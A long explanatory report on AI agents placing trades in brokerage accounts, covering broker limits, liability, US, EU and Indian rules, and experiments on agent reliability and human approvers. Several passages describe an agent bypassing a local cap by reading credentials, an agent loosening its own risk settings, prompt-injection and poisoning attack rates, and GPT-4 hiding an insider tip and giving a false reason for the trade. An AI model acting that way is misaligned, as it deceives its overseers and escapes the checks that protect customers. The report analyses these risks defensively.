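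These exclusions bring the partition close to the cash-only account described earlier, in which losses can't exceed the balance. Options need some care. One of the company's sample instructions has the agent sell call options against shares the account already holds. A call gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price. As long as those shares stay in the account, the customer can deliver them and can't end up owing more.

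A customer can qualify by approving and submitting at least ten of the agent's orders over two weeks, each worth at least $100, according to Inskip. Interactive Brokers later added a 12-question knowledge check as an alternative.

Neither route shows that the agent is reliable. Ten approvals without an error are too few to rule out a high error rate, as Taneja and Weber calculated, and the agent may have made errors in these ten, because a customer can correct a draft before submitting it. The questions test the customer, who will no longer be approving the orders. They may still help if a customer who understands the risks puts less money into the partition.

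Stopping the agent takes two steps: revoking its access and then canceling its open orders. A customer can revoke access at any time, but this does not cancel orders that are pending or partly filled. Because the partition accepts only day orders, a leftover order will last until the end of that day at most, but it could still fill before then. Revoking access first is safer because an agent that still has access could send new orders. Under Robinhood's agreement for employee testers, disabling the agent also stops new instructions but leaves submitted orders in place.

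### Limits on the orders themselves

When no person approves each order, the remaining protection comes from hard limits, and these vary a great deal.

| Broker and connection | What caps an agent's order | Where the agent can trade |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | The cash in the partition | The partition only |
| Robinhood | The money available in the agent account | The agent account only |
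| Webull, local server | $10,000 and 1,000 shares by default | The main account |
| tastytrade | $50,000 of buying power by default | Any account the customer's credentials can reach |
| Public, Agentic Brokerage | No cap the customer can set | The main account, or an optional dedicated one |

The mistaken $2,400 order for 200 shares of Ford would pass every limit in the table if the account held enough money. The defaults at Webull and tastytrade are meant to stop much larger mistakes. A customer who normally spends $200 at a time gets far more protection by lowering the cap to $500, which both brokers allow. Webull also lets customers restrict trading to a list of symbols, so a list containing only Ford would stop an order for the wrong carmaker.

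A cap's effect also depends on what it measures. tastytrade's cap applies to buying power, the amount of the account's capacity that an order uses. In Wang and Saxena's example of the missing protective put, the complete trade would tie up about $400 in a cash account, while the unprotected put would tie up close to $10,000. A $1,000 cap would allow the first and block the second, but tastytrade's default cap of $50,000 would allow both.

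A simple limit on the number of orders can stop an agent from selling. NinjaTrader, a futures broker, avoids this problem. According to its *Safety & Disclosures*, customers can cap an agent's total exposure and its trading volume per session, and the software checks these caps on every opening order. Closing a position doesn't require an opening order, so an agent that has reached its cap should still be able to close its positions.

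NinjaTrader also tells customers to keep their loss limits in place with the `update_risk_settings` command. If the agent can call that command, it can loosen the limits meant to restrain it, so NinjaTrader's advice to require approval for any action that changes something is especially important for `update_risk_settings`.

A limit is also weaker if it runs on a computer the agent can use. tastytrade describes its checks as "enforced server-side, so an agent cannot skip them", but the customer downloads the server and runs it on their own machine. The cap is a setting on that machine, and the account credentials are usually in a configuration file there too. An agent that can read files and run commands could find the credentials and send orders to tastytrade's ordinary API, where the trial run is recommended but not required. An agent that reaches the broker only through a hosted server,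 such as Webull's, cannot bypass the checks this way. A customer who prefers a local server should block the agent's access to its files.

Default settings matter most on the first day of use. tastytrade's server connects to live accounts unless the customer names the practice environment, because the practice system can't supply most price data. If the customer mistypes the name, the server connects to the practice environment. Webull's local server starts in its practice environment, and Kraken's default tools can't place live orders.

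### The AI developers' own rules

Model developers also set rules, which matter most for browser agents because these can bypass a broker's gate. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the product to ask permission before making a purchase and to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. The following month, Anthropic began testing a browser extension for Claude and blocked it from financial services websites.

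A trained refusal is a tendency of the model and can fail like any other output, whereas a list of blocked sites is ordinary code that blocks every site on it. Both descriptions cover the products as they were in 2025, and the companies have since moved further into finance. In November 2026, Inskip listed both Claude and ChatGPT among the applications that place orders through brokers' MCP servers.

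The AI companies' written policies are broader and harder to apply. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including financial activities, without human review. They don't specify whether a $200 stock order in the customer's own account is high-stakes. Under Anthropic's September 2025 policy, a business that uses Claude to give consumers investment advice must have a qualified professional review that advice. This rule fits poorly when a customer connects their own copy of Claude to their own account.

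### Who pays for a mistake

Under the brokers' terms, customers bear the losses from an agent's mistakes. Robinhood's customers "assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", and the company says it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents. Interactive Brokers holds customers responsible for all orders their accounts submit. tastytrade does too, including orders placed while nobody is watching.

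In the Ford example, the customer ends up with $2,200 more stock than they wanted. If the price falls 3% before they notice and sell, they lose $66 on the excess, plus trading costs. If it rises, they keep the gain. The broker carried out the order it received, so under these terms it owes nothing. The model's developer is unlikely to owe much either. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the past year's fees.

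In a dispute, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with what the agent did, as InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reported. This review does not guarantee a refund, but it could show whether the fault lay with the customer's wording, the model or Robinhood's own software. A customer has a much better claim if the broker mishandled a correct order.

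The customer may face more than trading losses. Robinhood's agreement for employee testers holds the testers responsible if their agent's trading pattern amounts to market manipulation, even if they didn't intend it. One example is wash trading, which means trading with yourself in a way that creates a false appearance of activity. An agent running two strategies in one account could send a buy order and a sell order that match each other. According to the same agreement, testers who turn approvals off may not see quotes and disclosures that the app would normally show before a trade, including some that the law may require.

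In the US, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) steps in when a member brokerage fails and customers' cash or securities are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, of which at most $250,000 can be for cash. It does not cover a fall in the value of an investment, so it would not pay for an agent's bad trade at a solvent broker. Some products agents can trade, including futures at tastytrade and cryptocurrency at Robinhood, have no SIPC coverage.

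### What US rules require

The main US rule on automatic checks is the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, before language-model agents existed. It requires a broker with access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it. The checks must block orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, fall outside the broker's limits on price and size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks, with a narrow exception that lets another broker take on some of them. A cap that customers can change on their own computers can therefore add to these checks but can't replace them.

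An agent's order goes through these checks like any other, but they offer little protection to an individual customer. The rule is meant to keep a faulty order from endangering the broker or disrupting the market, and it lets each broker choose suitable limits. A limit that suits a firm with millions of customers will not stop a $2,400 purchase. The check for duplicates can also miss an agent's mistake, such as two $200 purchases a minute apart, because plenty of customers do the same thing on purpose. The rule applies to the firm with access to the exchange, which may be a market maker rather than the customer's own broker.

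FINRA has addressed agents more directly. In its 2026 oversight report, an annual review of risks for the firms it regulates, it warned about AI agents that act without a person validating what they do, as Finder notes, and that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them. The report is guidance for member firms on governing the technology they use, so it clearly covers an agent that a broker runs for its own staff. It applies less obviously to a customer's own copy of Claude, connected from outside, because the firm didn't choose the model or write its instructions.

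Built-in agents fall between the two, since the broker provides the product and another company provides the model, and this could affect who pays for a loss. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a US broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. If a built-in agent's proposal counted as the broker's recommendation, the broker would owe that duty. Robinhood's agreement for employee testers says that the agent's output is neither advice nor a recommendation, and that the tester directs the strategy, but a regulator or arbitrator would not have to accept that description. The argument that the broker made a recommendation would be stronger if the agent picked stocks on its own than if it carried out an instruction such as "buy $200 of Ford".

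In June 2026, House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, to ask how the agency oversees agentic trading, and requested an answer by July 31. A Finder guide updated after Robinhood's September announcements still described the regulatory framework as "being written".

### Rules in the European Union and India

Under the EU's MiFID II directive, trading is algorithmic when a computer decides such things as whether, when, at what price or how much to trade, with little or no human intervention. An agent that trades by itself meets this definition, but it may fall outside it if a person really decides on each order. The directive's duties on algorithmic trading apply to investment firms, not to retail customers.

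Two of those duties would address weaknesses in the retail products. A 2017 regulation requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. At Interactive Brokers, a customer who revokes an agent's access must still cancel its unexecuted orders separately. The regulation also requires firms to limit how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system must shut it off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A retail broker could similarly pause an agent after every 20 orders until the customer has looked at the account. This would let the customer catch a repeating error early without having to approve each order.

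India has rules specifically for algorithmic trading by retail customers. A February 2025 circular from its market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), makes brokers responsible for handling complaints about such trading and for monitoring their APIs. Each algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange, and the exchange can shut off all orders from a particular algorithm. Customers who write their own programs must register them only if they send orders faster than a set rate, which the exchanges initially put at ten per second. An agent that sends 20 orders a day would be far below that rate.

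SEBI classes an algorithm offered to customers as a "white box" if they can see and reproduce its logic, and as a "black box" if they can't. A provider of black boxes must register as a research analyst, keep a report on each algorithm and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. A short generated script could qualify as a white box. A language model that chooses trades looks much more like a black box, and a provider that updated its model every few months might have to register the algorithm again each time. Interactive Brokers does not offer its AI connection in India.

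## Experiments on trading agents: consistency, robustness and manipulation

A broker's limits determine the worst an agent can do, but within those limits a customer's results depend on how the agent behaves. To study this behavior, some experimenters give an agent the same task several times and compare the results. Others change something the agent relies on, such as the news it reads or its record of its holdings.

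### Repeating the same task

A common measure of consistency is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all k attempts. Suppose two agents each get 90% of orders right across ten kinds of order. The first has a 90% chance of getting any order right, so its pass^5 is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The second always gets nine kinds right and always gets the tenth wrong, so its pass^5 is 90%. A customer who knows which kind the second agent gets wrong can place those orders by hand, but the first agent could get any order wrong.

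Real agents fall between these two. In CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 67% of tasks on a single attempt and 58% on all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 30% (0.67^3) three times running, so most of its failures fell on the same tasks each time. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on single attempts (68%) but lower on all three (53%), so anyone choosing by single-attempt scores would have picked the less consistent model.

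*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing agents on a retail customer's account. An agent talks to a simulated bank customer, looks up the bank's rules in roughly 700 documents and changes the account records. It succeeds only if the final records match the correct ones. In March 2026, the best models succeeded in about 25.5% of single attempts, and their reliability fell sharply over repeated trials. Scores have since roughly doubled. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max ranks first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

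Buying $200 of Ford stock is much easier than these tasks, so the scores do not predict how often an agent would get such an order wrong. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that the best models in the original test reached only about 40% even when the prompt included the necessary documents. Agents often fail when they have to apply a long set of rules to an account, a task closer to managing a portfolio under a customer's restrictions than to placing a single order.

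In a broader study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One set of tasks covered general research and file handling, and the other covered airline customer service, including refunds. Where a model allowed it, they set it to always pick the most probable token, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers.

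They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved a little, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

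Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different sequence. Sequence matters in a brokerage account because an agent that buys before it sells may not have enough cash, and checking a price after sending a market order is useless.

In the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models broke far fewer rules and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge violations, and they had only 26 tasks after excluding 24 with faulty answers or unclear wording. The ranking of errors is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

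Most models coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A customer who has tested an agent with one phrasing therefore can't assume that it will handle another equally well.

### Repeating the same trading decision

An agent's decisions can vary more in trading than in handling refunds, because there may be no single correct trade. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that models asked to buy, hold or sell produced different sequences of trades from identical market data, even when the software always took the most probable token. The models also tended to buy just after selling and to sell just after buying. Instructions such as a minimum holding period did not fully stop this.

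They attribute this to the model evaluating the market afresh at each step, with no built-in commitment to its last decision. Prices move continuously, but the model has only three actions to choose from, so a tiny change in an indicator can turn "hold" into "sell". They propose having the model write its strategy as code instead, so that randomness affects only the writing of the code.

An agent can make different trades from run to run and still earn similar returns. *EvolveTrade* (2026) ran each of its agents three times. A basic agent using GPT-5-mini returned an average of 1.89% in January 2025 (standard deviation 0.15 percentage points) and 4.15% in September (0.52 points). These spreads are far from the "extreme run-to-run variance" that Zhang and colleagues describe, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

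A replay experiment helps explain how both findings can be true. It appears in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues at DX Research Group (DXRG), which runs trading agents on cryptocurrency markets. The researchers saved 416 situations that their agents had faced over seven days and gave the same situations to Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models. They scored the decisions by regret, which is how far a decision falls short of the best result achievable in that situation. The three models' regret ranged only from 2.633% to 2.644%, with no statistically significant difference between them.

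The models differed greatly in how stable their choices were. In a second part with 280 cases, the experimenters removed the option of doing nothing and presented each situation to a model three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset, or switched between betting on a rise and a fall, in 35% of cases. The Qwen models did so in about 90 to 95%.

These changes did not measurably worsen performance because the choices were already no better than chance. On average, the models' picks ranked between the 48.6th and 50.8th percentiles of the available options, and random picks would rank at the 50th. Claude's greater stability therefore did not improve its decisions, and running it through all 416 situations cost $203.61, compared with $8.25 for one of the Qwen models.

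Barton and colleagues point out that the strategies were loosely worded, so several actions could satisfy the same strategy. Removing the option of doing nothing probably also increased changes, because a model that finds no good trade has to pick from several poor ones. An instruction such as "buy $200 of Ford" is much less open to interpretation, so a change of stock or direction would be an error.

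Unstable choices can also mislead a customer who approves each order. If the customer rejects a proposed trade and asks again, the agent may suggest a different one even though the market has not changed, and the customer could mistake this for a considered response to the rejection.

### Disturbing one part of an agent

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) changed one part of a trading agent at a time. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks in a replay of one October's prices, with no fees. They tested two designs, one that chose its own tools and one that went through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution.

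| Agent and disturbance | Return over the month | Largest fall from a peak | Largest share in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, undisturbed | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Flexible, genuine news added | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Flexible, false news added | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Flexible, instructions reversed | 0.9% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Flexible, false trades in its memory | 1.9% | 3.4% | 43% |
| Flexible, one holding always shown as zero | 9.8% | 3.1% | 63% |
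| Fixed stages, undisturbed | 0.9% | 1.6% | 19% |
| Fixed stages, instructions reversed | 0.6% | 1.8% | 16% |
| Fixed stages, a holding always shown as positive | −61.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

*Figures from Yan and colleagues, rounded.*

With genuine news, the flexible agent earned a higher return that month, but its largest holding doubled to 80% of the account. Reversing the directional cues in its instructions increased its trades from 47 to 391, and at one point the agent had nearly the whole account in one stock. The fixed-stage agent barely reacted to the same change, since its design left the model fewer decisions to make.

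The fixed-stage agent did far worse when the software misreported its holdings. The software kept listing shares the agent had already sold, so the agent kept selling them. The test account allowed short selling, and the agent built up short positions averaging more than six times its capital while the market rose. A cash account that blocks sales of shares it does not hold would have rejected those orders, regardless of the holdings reported to the agent.

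The flexible agent kept buying the same stock because the false record showed that it held none. Its return went up because the stock happened to rise. A customer who judged the agent by its returns would have concluded that it was working better than before.

Yan and colleagues report one figure for each condition, from a single month, so another month could show effects of quite different sizes and even reverse the sign of a return. *TradeTrap* also lists order execution as a target, but its main results cover only market information, strategy and records. Most of the disturbances assume an attacker who can reach the agent's instructions, files or data connection, but an ordinary bug could have the same effect as some of them. If a fault made a broker's server return yesterday's holdings, for example, an agent could buy the same shares again.

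### False news and planted instructions

Someone without access to a trading agent can still publish something for it to read. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash would respond to an unsourced report that a company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. Each model held 300 shares and received 108 descriptions of the market, three times each. Half of the descriptions included the report.

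DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the report, and Luna sold in 77%. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after large price falls if its position was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought after a fall. The models therefore responded much more uniformly to bad news than to prices. The tendency to sell persisted when the experimenters replaced the report with a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation.

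Wang and Saxena also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to the fake press release from 2000 that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold in at least 90% of cases when shown a 2013 message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account about explosions at the White House or a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of these 324 cases, usually noting that the report needed confirmation.

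Gemini's caution in one version of the test was misleading. With the original wording of the 2013 message, which named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the message a hoax. When the experimenters replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently recognized a famous event from its training data, which would not help against a new hoax. A backtest over well-known events can overstate an agent's judgment for the same reason.

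People fell for these hoaxes too, and Wang and Saxena did not test human traders, so their results do not show that an agent is easier to fool than its owner. They do show a weakness of a confirmation gate, because an approver who has read the same false report may find the agent's sell order reasonable. The gate helps more if the approver checks a second source before approving the order.

Prompt injection, by contrast, is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The resulting order may have nothing to do with the customer's goals, so an approver has a better chance of noticing it. Wang and Saxena cite a test of general-purpose agents in which such attacks succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that adapted to defenses succeeded far more often, in 63.3% of cases against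 GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. These rates don't come from trading accounts, where limits on tools and order sizes could reduce the harm.

Manipulation can also be more repeatable than ordinary trading decisions. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) tested attacks on teams of GPT-4.1 trading agents, and repeated 31 combinations of attack and team design three times. An attack's success rate differed by an average of only 4.2 percentage points between repetitions. An attacker may therefore be able to rely on an effect even if the agents' normal choices vary.

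### When many agents react together

A single retail sale has little effect on the price of a large stock, but agents built on the same few models may sell at the same time. Wang and Saxena simulated a market with up to 800 agents, each starting with 300 shares and following the measured behavior of the three models. The agents traded alongside investors who bought whenever the price fell below the asset's true value. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the false report caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 92% of runs. With 300 or more agents, it caused a fall of at least 5% in every run for all three models.

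The result depends on timing and market depth. Each simulated agent decided once every four minutes, so all the sales arrived within one four-minute period. When agents instead decided at intervals of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. The simulated market also resembled a thinly traded stock, and deeper markets took proportionally more agents to crash.

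Two controls outside the model removed nearly all of the agents' effect. One froze new orders after a sudden price fall, and the other stopped an agent from trading once its loss passed 3%. A conventional stop-loss, which sells when the price falls to a set level, made the price falls much worse. Each wave of sales triggered more stop-losses, and 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half. A stop-loss may still make sense for one customer, but a broker designing a default for thousands of similar agents has reason to prefer a limit that halts trading without selling.

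Published trading agents rarely include controls that work independently of the language model. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision. None of the seven designs with released code enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's code lacked the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. Two of the releases run programs written by the model directly on the user's computer, without isolation or code review.

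As published, none of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so the gaps matter only once a customer connects a release to an account. The broker's own limits then apply, and they may be much stronger than any in the agent's code.

### Whether better models trade better

Customers could expect these problems to shrink with each new model if general ability carried over to trading. Live tests are the fairest way to check, because a model can't have seen future prices in its training data. In *AI-Trader*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave six models current prices, their holdings and a set of tools, and left them to find any other information themselves. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks, 50 large Shanghai stocks and ten cryptocurrencies.

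Most of the agents had poor returns and weak risk management, and a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it traded. Agents that controlled risk well were more robust across markets. The agents also beat the market more easily in US stocks than in Chinese ones, so a good result in one market is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in another.

Two other benchmarks from 2025 had similar results. *LiveTradeBench* followed 21 models for 50 days and found that a high score on a popular chatbot ranking did not imply better trading. *StockBench* tested models including GPT-5 and Claude 4 over several months of recent prices. Most struggled to beat buying and holding the stocks, although a few earned more or limited their losses better.

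These are all 2025 models, and 50 days is a short time to tell skill from luck. In the DXRG replay, Claude Fable 5 chose no better than much cheaper models, which extends the finding to mid-2026. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which shared the lead in Artificial Analysis's September 2026 general ranking. Newer models may trade better, but the evidence so far gives no reason to assume so.

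Many customers don't need an agent to pick winning stocks. Someone who wants $100 invested every Friday needs one that carries out the instruction correctly, and the newer models' lower rate of rule violations is encouraging for that use. The trading benchmarks are evidence against the argument that an agent gives ordinary investors a professional's edge, but they are much less relevant to using one as a more convenient way to place orders.

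### An agent's account of its own trades

A confirmation gate usually shows the approver both the order and a reason for it. The best-known evidence that this reason can be false is an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), they had GPT-4 play a trader at an invented firm in a simulated market. Management had made clear that it disapproved of insider trading but was also pressing for better results. The model then received a tip about an unannounced merger.

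GPT-4 often bought the shares, and when it reported to its manager it consistently hid the tip and gave another reason, such as market trends, though nobody had told it to deceive. The experiment shows that a trading agent can do this, but it used one deliberately stressful scenario and a model that is now long out of date, so it doesn't establish how often current agents would.

Later work suggests that a model's stated reasons can be incomplete even without pressure to hide something. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. A trading agent could similarly propose a purchase because of a post it had read but cite the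 company's earnings as the reason.

An agent's report can also be wrong because the agent has lost track of events. In one *TradeTrap* test, false prices led an agent to buy Apple shares one day and sell them all the next. On the third day it reasoned as though it still held nine of them and decided to do nothing. An approver who relied on its summary of the portfolio would have been wrong about what the account held.

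Asking the agent how confident it is helps only partly. Rabanser and colleagues had models rate their confidence after each task, and recent models, especially Claude, were better calibrated, meaning that tasks they rated at 80% succeeded about 80% of the time. An approver also needs the ratings to be higher for good orders than for bad ones. Newer models' ratings were generally better in this respect on the airline tasks, but not on the general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

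Approvers should therefore base their decision on information that does not come from the agent. For the mistaken Ford order, the broker's own screen would show 200 shares and a cost of $2,400, whatever the agent's message said. The broker's list of holdings would reveal the missing Apple shares. Reading the order before the explanation is also safer, because a persuasive reason can make a wrong quantity easier to overlook.

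This check would not have caught the insider trade, since a purchase made on an illegal tip looks the same as any other. To find the reason for the purchase, someone would need a log, kept by ordinary software, of what the agent read before placing the order.

### From an experiment to a live account

None of these experiments shows how often an agent would fail in a particular account. Luna sold in 77% of cases after a false report, but how often it would sell in a year also depends on how many convincing false reports reach it. With two such reports a year, a customer could expect about 1.5 unwarranted sales of a whole position per year, and with one every ten years, about 0.08. The experimenters measured only the response, and they chose situations likely to provoke one.

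*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that changing the software around a model altered how well the same model complied with banking conduct rules, and that the effect differed from model to model. A result for Claude in a researcher's test program may therefore not hold for Claude connected to Robinhood, with different tools and instructions.

Returns are the hardest results to transfer to live trading, partly because many studies leave out the cost of trading. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, transaction costs were reported for 47, and 50 were reported to have been tested on data from after the period used to build them. An agent that makes 391 trades in a month can look acceptable when fees are left out and still lose money in a real account.

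In these experiments, the direction of an effect is a better guide than its size. Models from three developers sold in response to the same unsourced report, and false records of holdings led both designs in Yan and colleagues' study to take larger positions. A customer can act on such findings without knowing the exact failure rate, for example by capping how much of the account can go into one stock.

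## Experiments on people who approve what a machine proposes

The earlier calculation for a confirmation gate assumed that the approver catches 80% of wrong orders. In experiments, people checking images, commands or an agent's work have caught from about 5% to more than 90% of the problems. Much of the difference depends on how rare the problems are and what the checker looks at.

### The approver as a detector

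When an approver rejects a wrong order, psychologists call it a hit. Approving a wrong order is a miss, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. Two approvers can be equally good at telling wrong orders from sound ones and still have different miss rates, because one of them needs more evidence before rejecting an order.

Suppose an approver rates how suspicious each order looks and rejects any order that scores above a threshold. Sound orders average 0 and wrong orders average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall is d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d, where d is the gap between the averages (here 3) and p is the share of orders that are wrong. If one order in five is wrong, the best threshold is 1.96 and the approver misses 15% of the wrong orders. If one in 200 is wrong, the best threshold rises to 3.26 and the approver misses 60%. The approver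 can tell sound orders from wrong ones equally well in both cases, but when wrong orders are this rare, an approver who kept the lower threshold would reject far more sound orders than wrong ones.

A wrong order usually costs more than a needless rejection, so a customer may not want the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes. If a wrong order costs 20 times as much and one order in 200 is wrong, the best threshold is 2.27. The approver then misses 23% of wrong orders and rejects 1.2% of sound ones, close to the rates assumed earlier. But about three out of four rejections are false alarms, and the approver has to stay that suspicious all year.

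### Rare targets

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for a target. People missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%. The difference was larger in a smartphone game about airport screening, where players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

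Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers when they viewed them in a set with many cancers.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. An approver who watches one sound order after another fill as expected gets similar feedback, so they may become less suspicious.

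A higher threshold may not be the whole explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people could catch if allowed to correct their last answer. An order ticket is easier to read than an X-ray, so the miss rates may not apply to trading, but an approver can get bored or click too fast with either.

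### Automation bias

People who check a machine's proposals may also have automation bias, the tendency to accept a proposal without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Approving an order for 200 shares of Ford instead of $200 worth is an error of commission. If an agent fails to propose a sale the customer wanted and the customer doesn't notice, that is an error of omission. A confirmation gate can't help in that case because there is no order to approve.

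Some of the best controlled evidence comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations of the model's predictions did not eliminate the harm.

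Language-model advice can have the same effect. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received unaltered advice, even though all had taken a course on using AI.

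People can also make too little use of good advice, and an approver who does this would block sound orders. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone.

The size of the bias varies widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in an image before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a wrong judgment after correct advice in 29. Time pressure made the errors that followed wrong advice larger but not more common. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than members of the public of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task.

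### Supervising an agent that handles money

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people supervise an agent on everyday tasks, including financial ones. The 248 participants worked with an agent based on GPT-3.5, which wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and some could do neither.

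In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 US dollars. The agent's plan put both trades in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it would leave one out. Among participants who could not edit the plan, 80% to 89% said they trusted it. None completed the task correctly, even if they approved each step. Participants who could edit the plan succeeded 10% to 13% of the time. Approving steps did not help because participants saw the trade the agent proposed, but not the one it had left out.

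Trust was just as high for a flawed plan to pay a $12,000 credit-card debt. Across all six tasks, the agent finished correctly 54% of the time by itself and 56% when people could edit the plan and correct the steps, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some edits damaged good plans. In a task about setting alarms, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not correct the steps. Correcting steps helped most when the mistake was visible on the screen. In a travel task where the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary, step corrections raised success from 6% to 23%.

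GPT-3.5 is out of date, but a newer agent's rarer mistakes would not necessarily be easier to spot. The finding about trust is discouraging for strategy-level approval, because if a customer approves a plausible plan with a missing step, that step will be missing every time the plan runs.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, far less than the half minute assumed earlier for reading an order.

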